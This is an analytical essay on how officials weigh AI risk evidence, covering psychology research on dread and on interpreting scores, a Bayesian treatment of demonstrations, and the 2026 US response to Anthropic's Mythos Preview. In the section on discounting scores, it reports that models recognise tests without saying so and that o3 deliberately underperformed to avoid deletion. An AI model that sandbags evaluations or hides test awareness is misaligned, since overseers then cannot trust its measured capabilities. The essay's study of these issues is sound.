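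Finucane and colleagues cite the 1978 study, *How safe is safe enough?*, as an example of people seeing risk and benefit as opposites, but that study reports little systematic relationship between them, and the 2013 repeat didn't find one either. This conflict may be due to the design of those two studies, in which one group rated risks and a different group rated benefits, so no single person's feeling could influence both answers. In Finucane's experiments the same people rated both, which is closer to what an official does.

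If officials judge in this way, a frightening demonstration makes a model seem both more dangerous and less useful, so they would seem to lose less by restricting it. An evaluation score that causes no particular feeling would have neither effect.

The affect heuristic also makes it harder to separate the hypothesis from one of its rivals, that animosity toward the company led to the June order. Someone who dislikes a company may sincerely come to see its models as more dangerous, in which case animosity and a perceived capability jump would be parts of the same explanation. However, no experiment described here tested whether dislike of a technology's maker has this effect, and an official could also use danger as a pretext.

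### When the probability stops mattering

Evaluations often help officials mainly by changing their estimate of how likely a harm is. A new estimate can affect a decision only if the officials care whether the harm is likely or unlikely. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argued that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered assessment of it, and that when the two differ, the emotion often determines what people do. A vivid image of a disaster can be just as frightening when the chance is one in a thousand as when it is one in ten.

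*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) tested whether people pay less attention to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. In one experiment, students chose between $50 and meeting and kissing their favorite movie star. When both prizes were certain, 70% preferred the money, but when each had a 1% chance, 65% preferred the kiss. If people weighed probability the same way for both prizes, reducing both chances equally should not have reversed the preference.

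Another experiment is more relevant to regulation. Researchers asked students how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, or to avoid losing $20. The table gives their median answers.

| What they would pay to avoid | At a 1% chance | At a 99% chance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 times |
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 times |

The chance of harm was 99 times as high in the second column. Students would have paid much more to avoid the higher chance when money was at stake, but only slightly more when the harm was a shock. They would have paid $7 to remove a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to remove a 99% chance.

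The evidence on the movie star has since weakened. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known experiments at many sites, retested that choice. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records a failed replication, with a very small difference in the opposite direction (less than a tenth of a standard deviation). Many Labs 2 did not retest the electric shock, and other researchers have found similar differences between choices about medical treatments and choices about money. It is reasonable to keep the idea for frightening outcomes while doubting it for attractive ones.

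In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad the outcome would be, largely ignore its likelihood, and then demand laws against remote dangers. In a small survey, he asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. Making the risk ten times greater raised the amounts by much less than ten times, especially when the question described the cancer in gruesome detail. Sunstein thought governments should generally resist such demands and try to inform people, but he accepted that fear is itself a harm, which a government may sometimes have good reason to reduce.

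With probability neglect, evaluation scores would have little influence even on officials who read and believed them. Suppose testers conclude that a model has a 1% chance of enabling a serious attack rather than a 10% chance. An official picturing a city without electricity may want to block the model either way.

But an official can take strong action against an unlikely harm without neglecting its probability. Removing a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage is worth up to $1 billion, which might justify restricting the model. If the chance were 0.01%, removing it would be worth up to $10 million. An official who wanted the same restriction in both cases would be neglecting probability, but we can't tell that from a single decision.

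### Driving after 11 September 2001

In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer looked for evidence that dread changes what people do, which ratings and hypothetical choices don't show. After the hijackings of 2001, many Americans avoided flying. Driving the same distance is more dangerous, so he expected road deaths to rise. Comparing the last three months of 2001 with the same months in earlier years, he estimated about 350 extra deaths, more than the number of passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked planes. In a 2006 follow-up covering the twelve months after the attacks, he put the number at about 1,500.

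Other researchers have disputed both the size of the effect and its cause. Blalock and colleagues (2009), in *Driving Fatalities After 9/11*, used a different statistical model and estimated a much higher toll of 327 deaths a month in late 2001. Su and colleagues (2009), in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, found that the rise was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, and that fatal crashes there involved more drink and drug offenses. They concluded that the rise came from stress making people drive worse, not from a nationwide switch from planes to cars.

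Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) replied in *9/11, Act II* by comparing states. The increase in driving was only weakly related to a state's closeness to New York, and much more strongly to how good its driving opportunities were. This supports the idea that people switched to cars, but it also shows that fear alone doesn't determine behavior, because people need a convenient way to act on it.

Some people probably died because they avoided flying, though the number is very uncertain. The study also draws attention to the danger of the alternative. Restricting a model that can find software flaws protects against attackers who would have used it, but also takes it away from people repairing those flaws. Someone preoccupied with the attack may overlook the second effect.

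### What surveys find about AI

Direct evidence on AI comes mainly from surveys. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed answers from 1,099 American adults to the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. They measured perceived risk by asking whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the respondent, other Americans or future generations. They compared these answers with support for slowing AI development and for banning some kinds of AI, including AI smarter than humans.

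Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both a slowdown and bans. After controlling for age, politics, trust and other characteristics, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) in perceived risk was associated with a rise in support of 0.49 standard deviations for a slowdown and 0.59 for bans. Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation in support it explained from 28% to 46% for a slowdown and from 20% to 46% for bans.

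Trust mattered less. People who trusted AI systems were less likely to support either policy, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support a slowdown. Trust in government went with more support for both policies, but only when the analysis compared people with similar levels of trust in AI systems and companies. In the raw answers, people who said they trusted governments were less supportive of a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because they also tended to trust companies and AI.

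These figures don't show that fear of AI makes people want restrictions. Bullock and colleagues say they couldn't test causes. Someone who already wants a ban may therefore describe the risks as greater, and a general dislike of AI could lead people both to see more risk and to want restrictions, much as the affect heuristic predicts. The survey also asked how likely or possible harm was, but did not measure dread on the psychometric scales.

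Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used an experiment that better isolates what people want. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Differences in how often people chose a proposal therefore show the effect of these features.

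People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the proposals' other two features. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, while in China the difference was too small to be statistically clear. It was also stronger among people who considered AI risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally. This link with beliefs is again correlational, since the researchers could randomize the proposals but not what respondents believed about AI.

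The two studies agree on perceived risk but not on trust. Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms predicted whether people thought AI needed regulation. They asked a much milder question in more countries, so the findings may not contradict each other. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that fear explains everything. In a 2023 German telephone survey of 1,506 people, it found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they considered the EU's planned rules adequate.

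None of these surveys measured officials, who may well judge differently. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than other respondents. Most senior officials would fit that description. Officials may also judge as Slovic's experts did, mostly by the death figures. But a cabinet secretary is rarely an expert on hacking, and may react to a demonstrated jailbreak more like the League of Women Voters than like the experts. Only experiments on officials can settle this. Officials can also respond to public fear without sharing it, because voters and journalists will expect an answer.

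The surveys asked about AI in general too. They can help explain why a government might favor regulation, but the hypothesis is about why it restricts one model but not a similar one. A person's overall fear of AI can't explain that difference, since it is the same for both models.

### Whether dread is a mistake

Whether dread should influence officials is a separate question from whether it does. Slovic argued in 1987 that the public often lacks information but has a richer idea of risk than experts do, because it includes legitimate concerns that a count of expected deaths leaves out. A skier chooses to face danger, for example, while a family living near a chemical plant may have had no say. People can reasonably want stricter rules for the plant even if skiing kills as many people. They can also reasonably want stricter rules when a disaster would destroy a whole community, or when one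 group profits from a technology while another bears the risk.

Sunstein rejected much of this in *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's collected work. He thought that ordinary people disagree with experts mostly because they overlook benefits, misjudge how common a danger is and neglect probability. A government that follows their fears, he argued, will spend heavily on frightening but minor hazards and too little on more serious ones that frighten people less. He wanted officials to check their first reactions with cost-benefit analysis, though he accepted that people might still care more about some kinds of death after careful thought. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) answered in *Fear of Democracy* that disputes over risk often reflect different ideas of a good society, so leaving them to experts means ignoring some citizens' values.

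Both sides have a point, and the experiments don't settle the disagreement. People in the shock experiment ignored a probability they knew, which is hard to defend as a value. But people also care about consent and catastrophe, as the psychometric ratings show, and it is hard to call that an error.

The dispute affects how strict frontier AI rules should be. If Slovic is right, a government can properly restrict models that might help someone shut down a power grid at a lower capability threshold than estimated deaths alone would justify. On Sunstein's view, it should first compare the expected harm with the restriction's drawbacks, including what defenders would lose.

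The dispute matters much less to which models cross the threshold. Two models that can do the same damage, with equally strong safeguards and equally wide access, should cause the same dread. Slovic's argument does not justify restricting only the one that had an alarming demonstration.

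## What a score and a demonstration each tell an official

An official who restricts only the model that had an alarming demonstration may do so because the demonstration is the only evidence they know how to interpret, not because they fear the model. Anyone can understand "it took over the whole network", but few people outside the field could say whether 73% on a hacking test is a high score.

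### Why a lone number carries little weight

A number's evaluability is how easily a person can tell, seeing it alone, whether it is good or bad. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, showed its effect with two imaginary second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Hsee asked 116 students how much they would pay if they were music majors with $10 to $50 to spend.

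Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the one with 20,000 entries, but students who saw only one tended to offer more if it was the smaller, undamaged one. The second difference was weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce one as large about one time in ten, but the reversal was far too big to be luck. Hardly any student knows how many entries a music dictionary should have, so 20,000 means little without 10,000 for comparison, whereas everyone knows that a torn cover is bad.

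In another experiment, Hsee varied how much people knew about the number. He had 202 students price CD players. One player held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students knew that lower distortion meant better sound. Students who knew only this offered more for the better-sounding player when they saw the two together, but more for the 20-disc player when they saw only one. Students who also learned that most players fell between 0.002% and 0.012% offered more for the better-sounding player either way. They still didn't feel very sure what the rating meant. Their average understanding of it was 2.53 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.98 for students who hadn't seen the range. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies with similar reversals.

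A score of "73% on expert-level tasks", like the number of entries in a dictionary, is hard to judge without a comparison, whereas a successful jailbreak is as easy to recognize as a defect as a dictionary's torn cover. An official warned about a single product is likely to judge that product alone, so a demonstration should influence that official more than a score would, even if the official feels no dread.

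A comparison helps officials interpret a score, but someone has to choose which one to use. According to AISI, no model could complete any of its expert-level tasks before April 2025, so Mythos Preview's 73% looks like an enormous leap. It looks ordinary next to GPT-5.5, which did about as well when AISI compared the two. Both comparisons are accurate. The first shows how fast the whole field has moved, while the second helps show whether Mythos Preview is unusual, which an official needs to know before restricting it alone.

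So whoever writes the briefing has a good deal of influence. Hsee advised manufacturers to advertise their product side by side with a rival's if it was better on a quality that was hard to judge, and to avoid the comparison if its advantage was obvious. By the same logic, a company that wanted officials to worry about a competitor's jailbreak would do best not to mention any other model.

Students pricing CD players are in a very different position from officials handling a security threat, but Hsee's explanation suggests which officials the effect should influence most. He thought people found a number hard to judge when they didn't know the range of values it could take. CAISI's testers see such scores constantly, so they should be fairly resistant. The power to restrict a model lies with a cabinet secretary, who sees one or two scores a year and should be much less resistant.

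### Experiments on people who make policy

The best evidence on how policy staff respond to numbers comes from research on economic development. Vivalt and Coville (2023) recruited 400 people for *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 21% were policymakers (program officers and mid-level staff in government ministries), and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

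Participants first spread probabilities over the possible effects of a school program on enrollment. They then saw two hypothetical study results, either above or below their own expectation, with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none. Finally they stated their beliefs again. The researchers measured how far each person had moved toward the new result:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

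A person who ignores the result has a k of 0, and one who adopts it completely has a k of 1. The correct value under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is

k = v₀ / (v₀ + v₁)

where v₀ is the variance (spread) of the person's original belief and v₁ is the variance of the new result. A vague result has a large v₁, so it should change the estimate less.

Participants didn't reduce k enough when the interval was wide. Vivalt and Coville estimated that after six studies a typical participant would be left with a 95% range 2.2 percentage points wide, 31% narrower than the 3.2 points the evidence justified. However, only one of the three versions of the direct test for this neglect reached statistical significance. A follow-up gave a clearer result by letting online workers spend tokens on study results of varying precision. Given their own initial beliefs, they should have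 valued the most precise result about eight times as much as the least precise, but they offered only 1.3 times as much.

Participants also gave more weight to results that were better than they expected than to results that were worse. I wouldn't apply this finding to national security, because a large effect is good news for someone running a school program, but it isn't clear whether an official looking for threats would treat a high hacking score as good news or bad.

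The neglect of uncertainty probably carries over better to security officials. Policymakers, aid staff and researchers showed no significant difference in bias, so it doesn't seem specific to one profession. Vivalt and Coville also note that senior officials often rely on briefings from the kind of staff they studied, which is surely true of security officials too. But this bias makes people trust uncertain numbers too much. An official who had it would treat "3 of 10 attempts" as more precise than its range of 11% to 60% justifies and would overreact to the score, whereas the hypothesis requires officials to underreact.

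Policy staff don't always ignore uncertainty either. In another part of the study, 308 participants divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide intervals for cash transfers allocated 8.4 percentage points less to them, and those who saw larger effects allocated 7.1 points more. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues found that Brazilian municipal officials were willing to pay for research findings. In a companion experiment, information about tax reminder letters influenced what mayors did.

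*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports a field experiment about AI itself. In late 2021, the researchers emailed about 7,300 US state legislators on behalf of an AI think tank. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked a link, signed up for a webinar or attended one.

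*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that engagement was 34% higher with stories than in the control group, and 28% higher with expert information. It concludes that the two worked equally well. This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which vivid stories get officials' attention but dry facts don't.

The experiment is weak evidence about the White House, though. A click shows that a legislator or an aide was interested, not that they would decide to restrict something. National security officials also don't learn about dangerous models from unsolicited email. And the experiment didn't compare a demonstration with a score, because the story about Robert Williams described a harm to one man, and a fact sheet can include an explanation of its numbers.

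Research on other subjects suggests that a message can get attention without winning support. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomized trials of emails about substance use, sent to federal and state policymakers already active on the issue. A sender's own story increased clicks in the first two trials. But Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. A dramatic demonstration might similarly draw an official's attention to a model and then make the official suspicious of whoever presented it.

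### Good reasons to discount a score

An official may also be right to pay little attention to a score. If the test is saturated, the official learns very little from hearing that two models scored about the same. AISI limits how much text a model can process on its hacking tasks partly because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

Testers may also fail to get the best out of a model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Project Naptime then put the same model in a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. An official who had relied on the 5% figure would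 have badly underestimated what the model could do.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testing can prove a model has at least a certain level of ability, but can't establish the most it can do. That seems right as a matter of proof, though if skilled testers fail to draw out an ability, that is still evidence the model lacks it. For misuse by people, they accept that testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. Government testers have some advantages, since developers often give them versions without safeguards. It is much harder to be confident that they could outdo another country's intelligence service.

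A model can also recognize that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) reports that Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but OpenAI's o3 did underperform on purpose in one case. OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research gave it a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted, and o3 worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed. The note was contrived, and real tests don't threaten models with deletion, but the example shows that a model can choose to score low.

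All of these problems can make a dangerous model look safer than it is, so they give an official good reason to distrust a reassuring score but little reason to dismiss an alarming one.

Because tests differ from real conditions, their results can overstate or understate what a model can do. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, which is a reason to discount a success there. But AISI also warns against reading too much into Mythos Preview's early failure on Cooling Tower, its simulated industrial plant. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test didn't show whether it could attack the industrial ones. An official could not conclude from that failure that power stations were safe.

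### What one success proves

A demonstration avoids several of these problems. If a model has taken over a realistic network once, it can do so under those conditions, regardless of its average performance. This holds even if the test was saturated or the model sometimes recognizes tests.

An average score can also hide the capability an official should worry about. Suppose 199 of a test's 200 tasks are routine and the other is an attack that would shut down a hospital. A model that learns to carry out the attack gains half a percentage point. If it also gets slightly worse at two routine tasks, its score may not rise. The harm depends on that one task, so a demonstration of it is far more informative than the score.

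But a demonstration doesn't show how often the model succeeds, how much an expert helped it, or how many failed attempts the audience never saw. If a model succeeds 1% of the time and a team makes 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The team can then show a genuine success by a model that fails 99% of the time. The official should ask how many attempts the team made, and can then begin to estimate a success rate, which is a kind of score.

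Nor can one success show that older models or existing tools would have failed at the same job.

### How far a demonstration should change an estimate

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model adds a dangerous ability, meaning one that attackers can't already get from other models or tools. Someone then demonstrates the model breaking into a system. Assume that such a demonstration would exist for 80% of models that add a dangerous ability but only 4% of models that don't. The demonstration is then 20 times as likely if the model adds a dangerous ability as if it doesn't.

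Of 1,000 hypothetical new models like this one, about 50 would add a dangerous ability, and 40 of those would produce the demonstration. Of the other 950, 38 would produce it too. Since 40 of the 78 alarming demonstrations would be real warnings, seeing one should raise the official's estimate that this model adds a dangerous ability from 5% to about 51%.

The general rule is easiest to write with odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19:

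new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (1/19) × 20 = 20/19

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Odds of 20 to 19 equal a probability of about 51%.

Now suppose that testers give the same job to weaker models and they do it too. Almost any recent model, dangerous or not, could then be expected to produce the demonstration. If 76% of models that add nothing dangerous would produce it, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 1.05, and the official's estimate should be about 5%, almost where it began, even though the demonstration is just as vivid.

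The table gives the new estimate for several starting points.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 1% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weaker models do it just as often) | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| 20 | 17% | 51% | 83% |

Two officials can therefore reason soundly from the same demonstration and still reach very different conclusions. One who already thought the model was probably a big advance will become nearly certain, while a sceptic will still think it unlikely. Their starting estimates, however, may rest on publicity.

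A baseline comparison has to be fair to have this effect. Testers who show an older model which part of a program contains the flaw have made the task easier than searching the whole program. The older model's success then lowers the likelihood ratio, but perhaps not all the way to 1. Anthropic's claim that weaker models could reproduce the Fable 5 report therefore depends partly on whether those models were shown where to look. Even a fair comparison only removes one reason for alarm. It leaves the official's original 5% in place and doesn't prove the new model harmless.

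The same arithmetic shows why it matters how hard testers try. If they would find a dangerous ability 90% of the time when it exists, and they find nothing, a 5% estimate that the ability exists should fall to about 0.5%. If their methods would find it only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 4.8%, so an official can reasonably ignore a clean result from careless testers.

Repeated reports can also mislead an official. Two independent demonstrations, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, would raise a 5% estimate to about 95%. But if the second report only repeats the first, it adds no evidence, and the estimate should stay at the 51% reached after the first. An official who hears about the same jailbreak from a company, a colleague and a newspaper may easily count it three times.

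### When thin evidence is enough

Even a good estimate doesn't settle whether to restrict a model. A simple rule compares what the restriction would cost with the harm it would be expected to prevent:

restrict if p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the model adds the dangerous ability, H is the harm the restriction would prevent if the model does add it, and C is the loss the restriction would cause, including from software flaws that defenders would fail to fix without the model. Dividing both sides by H gives C/H, the lowest probability that justifies acting.

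Suppose that restricting a model costs $50 million a week and would prevent $500 million of harm a week if the danger is real. The official should restrict the model if the probability that the danger is real is above 10%. The demonstration raises the estimate from 5% to 51%, so the expected harm prevented is about $255 million a week. Restricting the model is then clearly reasonable, even though the chance of a false alarm is almost one in two. If a baseline comparison later brings the estimate back to 5%, the expected benefit falls to $25 million a week and the official should lift the restriction.

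With other figures, the demonstration makes no difference. If the possible harm is $5 billion a week, the threshold is 1%, and the official should have restricted the model before the demonstration. If it is $80 million a week, the threshold is about 63%, and even the demonstration doesn't justify a restriction. A demonstration should change a careful official's decision only when the threshold lies between the official's estimates before and after seeing it.

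Acting on thin evidence makes most sense when the restriction is light, short and easy to reverse, and when better evidence is on its way. A one-week pause while testers run a baseline comparison may be justified even if the probability of danger is too low to justify an open-ended ban. Acting on thin evidence also makes more sense before a company releases a model's weights, because nobody can recall files that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can later switch off a model that runs only on its own servers.

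A fast restriction after a single demonstration can therefore fit the rule. The official's decision after seeing a baseline comparison is more revealing. An official who keeps the restriction in place at 5% must think the harm would be at least $1 billion a week, think the comparison was unfair, or be considering something the rule leaves out.

Fear of blame may lead officials to restrict a model even when they understand its scores well. If a model helps someone shut down a power grid, people will ask which official let it stay on sale. But if a hospital is attacked through a flaw that a restricted model would have found, hardly anyone will trace the attack to the restriction. An official who expects to be blamed only for the first kind of mistake has a reason to restrict models at a much lower probability of harm than the public interest would justify.

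## How one announcement became a government response

Senior officials seldom test a model themselves. They hear about it from a company, a colleague or a newspaper, each of which passes on only some of the facts and adds a judgment of how serious they are. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed the US government on Mythos Preview before announcing it publicly. On the day of the announcement, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of large banks. Eight weeks later President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models.

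### Social amplification

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause large public reactions. Their framework starts with a risk event, which can be an accident, a discovery or a worrying report. The event produces signals, or pieces of information about the hazard, which most people receive through "amplification stations" such as scientists, government agencies, newspapers, campaign groups and friends.

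People notice only part of a signal and interpret it, often with mental shortcuts such as the affect heuristic. They attach values to it and discuss it with people they trust. Then they decide whether to tolerate the hazard or act against it, and they pass on their own version of the message. Large volumes of information, drama, open disagreement among experts, and words with frightening associations all tend to strengthen the response.

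The response then has further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits, new regulation or lasting distrust. People react to these as well, so the damage can reach companies that had nothing to do with the event. In the 1980s, Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it.

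Stations can also weaken a signal. Kasperson and colleagues' examples include indoor radon and driving without a seat belt, which drew little public interest despite good evidence of harm. Experts can be the first to filter the information. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing a fumigant called ethylene dibromide while the public was worried about contaminated food and water. The agency concentrated on those two sources, although it knew that leaded gasoline was also a significant one. Politicians and journalists therefore heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about exposure through the air.

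Evidence that people amplified a warning about an AI model doesn't show that they overreacted. Kasperson and colleagues rejected the idea that there is one true risk, which society then distorts. That goes too far for hacking, since a model either can or can't break into a given network, but they were right that a public reaction can correct an expert assessment that left something out.

The main criticism of the framework is that it explains outcomes better than it predicts them. Any station can strengthen or weaken a signal, so someone who already knows the outcome can always use the framework to explain it. If officials had ignored Mythos Preview, the framework would have explained that too. Kasperson and colleagues conceded that the predictive power of a full theory "must await the test of time".

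One part of the framework has experimental support. In an experiment described by Jagiello and Hills (2018), people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the retelling amplified the risk. In April 2026, the first link between the announcement and the government response was much shorter than such a chain, because Anthropic briefed officials directly.

### Cascades, focusing events and policy windows

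*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how alarm can keep growing without new evidence. People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind, so the more they hear about it, the more likely it seems and the more they talk about it. Some join in because they take other people's concern as evidence, while others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid seeming careless. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade and noted that activists or companies may start one on purpose. An official with ten worried colleagues may therefore have little more evidence of danger than an official with one.

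The political scientist Thomas Birkland used disasters such as earthquakes and oil spills to study why some events suddenly command official attention. In *After Disaster* (1997), he described a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that causes harm or suggests greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at the same time, so officials can't deal with the problem quietly before anyone else raises it. The Mythos announcement was sudden and suggested worse to come, but the possible harm extended to almost everyone who uses software, and officials knew before the public did.

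In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that governments act when they take a problem seriously, someone has already worked out a proposal, and the politics are favorable, all at the same time. He called this a policy window and thought it usually closed quickly. His theory helps explain why a response may fit the event badly, since officials often adopt a proposal that predates it. It also implies that alarm will not produce a policy when the politics are against it.

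### What officials knew on 7 April

The earliest official responses came before AISI had published any results on Mythos Preview, and the later ones came after.

| Date in 2026 | Official response | AISI results public by then |
|---|---|---|
| About a week before 7 April | Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent question technology chiefs | None |
| 7 April | Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Powell warn bank chiefs | None |
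| 30 April | Press reports that the White House opposes wider access | First results for Mythos Preview |
| 21 May | Trump calls off the signing of an order | Results for GPT-5.5 and a newer Mythos Preview as well |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order | The same |

The first date comes from a CNBC report summarized in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei was on the call, along with the heads of Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies. If the date is right, press coverage of the announcement can't have caused officials' first interest.

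The announcement relied heavily on demonstrations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described "a leap in these cyber skills" and thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic also published test scores, but readers need no technical training to be impressed that a flaw went unnoticed for 27 years.

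The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

On the same day, Bessent and Powell met the chief executives of five large banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they arranged the meeting at short notice to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. They also invited the head of JPMorgan, who couldn't attend, but JPMorgan was already one of Anthropic's launch partners.

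AISI published the first independent results within the following week, and they confirmed that Mythos Preview was stronger than earlier models. Willison (2026) discussed the results on 14 April in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*.

Bessent and Powell may have had better information than the public did. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had briefed NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect systems such as banks and power plants. The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that AISI had early access to the model, so AISI could have shared findings privately. Officials may therefore have seen measurements before they acted, even though outsiders couldn't yet check Anthropic's account.

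Vance's role is less clear. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* links the vice president's growing concern to a White House briefing on Mythos. It also describes an April call that included Elon Musk, who wasn't on CNBC's list, so there may have been two calls. According to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by SarkariForms, Vance worried about attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments weren't equipped to handle.

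### Whether the bank briefing was an overreaction

The briefing is easy to justify if officials should act when the harm they expect to prevent outweighs the burden of acting. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting, and nobody lost access to a model, so even a small chance that Anthropic was right was reason enough to hold the briefing. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, defended it in similar terms, saying in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) that the purpose was to make sure the bankers were aware of the risks.

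Animosity toward Anthropic doesn't explain this episode well. The Treasury took the company's warning seriously even though Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's presence showed that the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to that dispute.

How officials ran the meeting is easier to criticize. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* notes that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. If hackers later break into one of those banks, investors may argue that its board ignored a warning from the country's most senior financial regulators. Neither side would have an official record of what the warning was.

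The same essay proposes that regulators decide in advance when such a meeting is justified. One condition would be a credible technical assessment that a model is materially better than earlier technology at finding or exploiting flaws. This condition comes close to requiring a baseline comparison, and there is no public evidence that Bessent and Powell had one.

The choice of guests is also questionable. AISI's results showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, which seem more typical of a rural hospital than of Goldman Sachs. It made sense to start with large banks because the failure of one could damage the whole economy. But the smaller organizations Vance worried about would normally look to CISA for help, and CISA did not have the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model, CAISI was reportedly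 testing it and the Treasury was negotiating for access. CISA had by then lost more than a third of its workforce. Defense One (2026) dates CISA's access to June.

The strongest objection is that the meeting may have added to the alarm. A sudden summons from Bessent and Powell suggests serious danger, whatever they told the bankers. Three days later the Bank of Canada discussed Mythos with the country's main banks, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting. These regulators' concern was some confirmation of Anthropic's evidence only if they had judged it for themselves rather than followed Washington, and it is hard to tell which happened in an availability cascade.

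State officials also passed on the warning. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a California Cybersecurity Integration Center bulletin dated 28 April, gave a release date that was a week too late, though the mistake was harmless. The bulletin relayed information from Anthropic, so it is not independent evidence for the company's warning.

### What withholding a model tells people

Kasperson and colleagues used the term "signal value" for what an event seems to reveal about future danger. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview had high signal value. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the decision a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models. A company that turns away customers also seems to be acting against its own interests, which makes its warning more believable.

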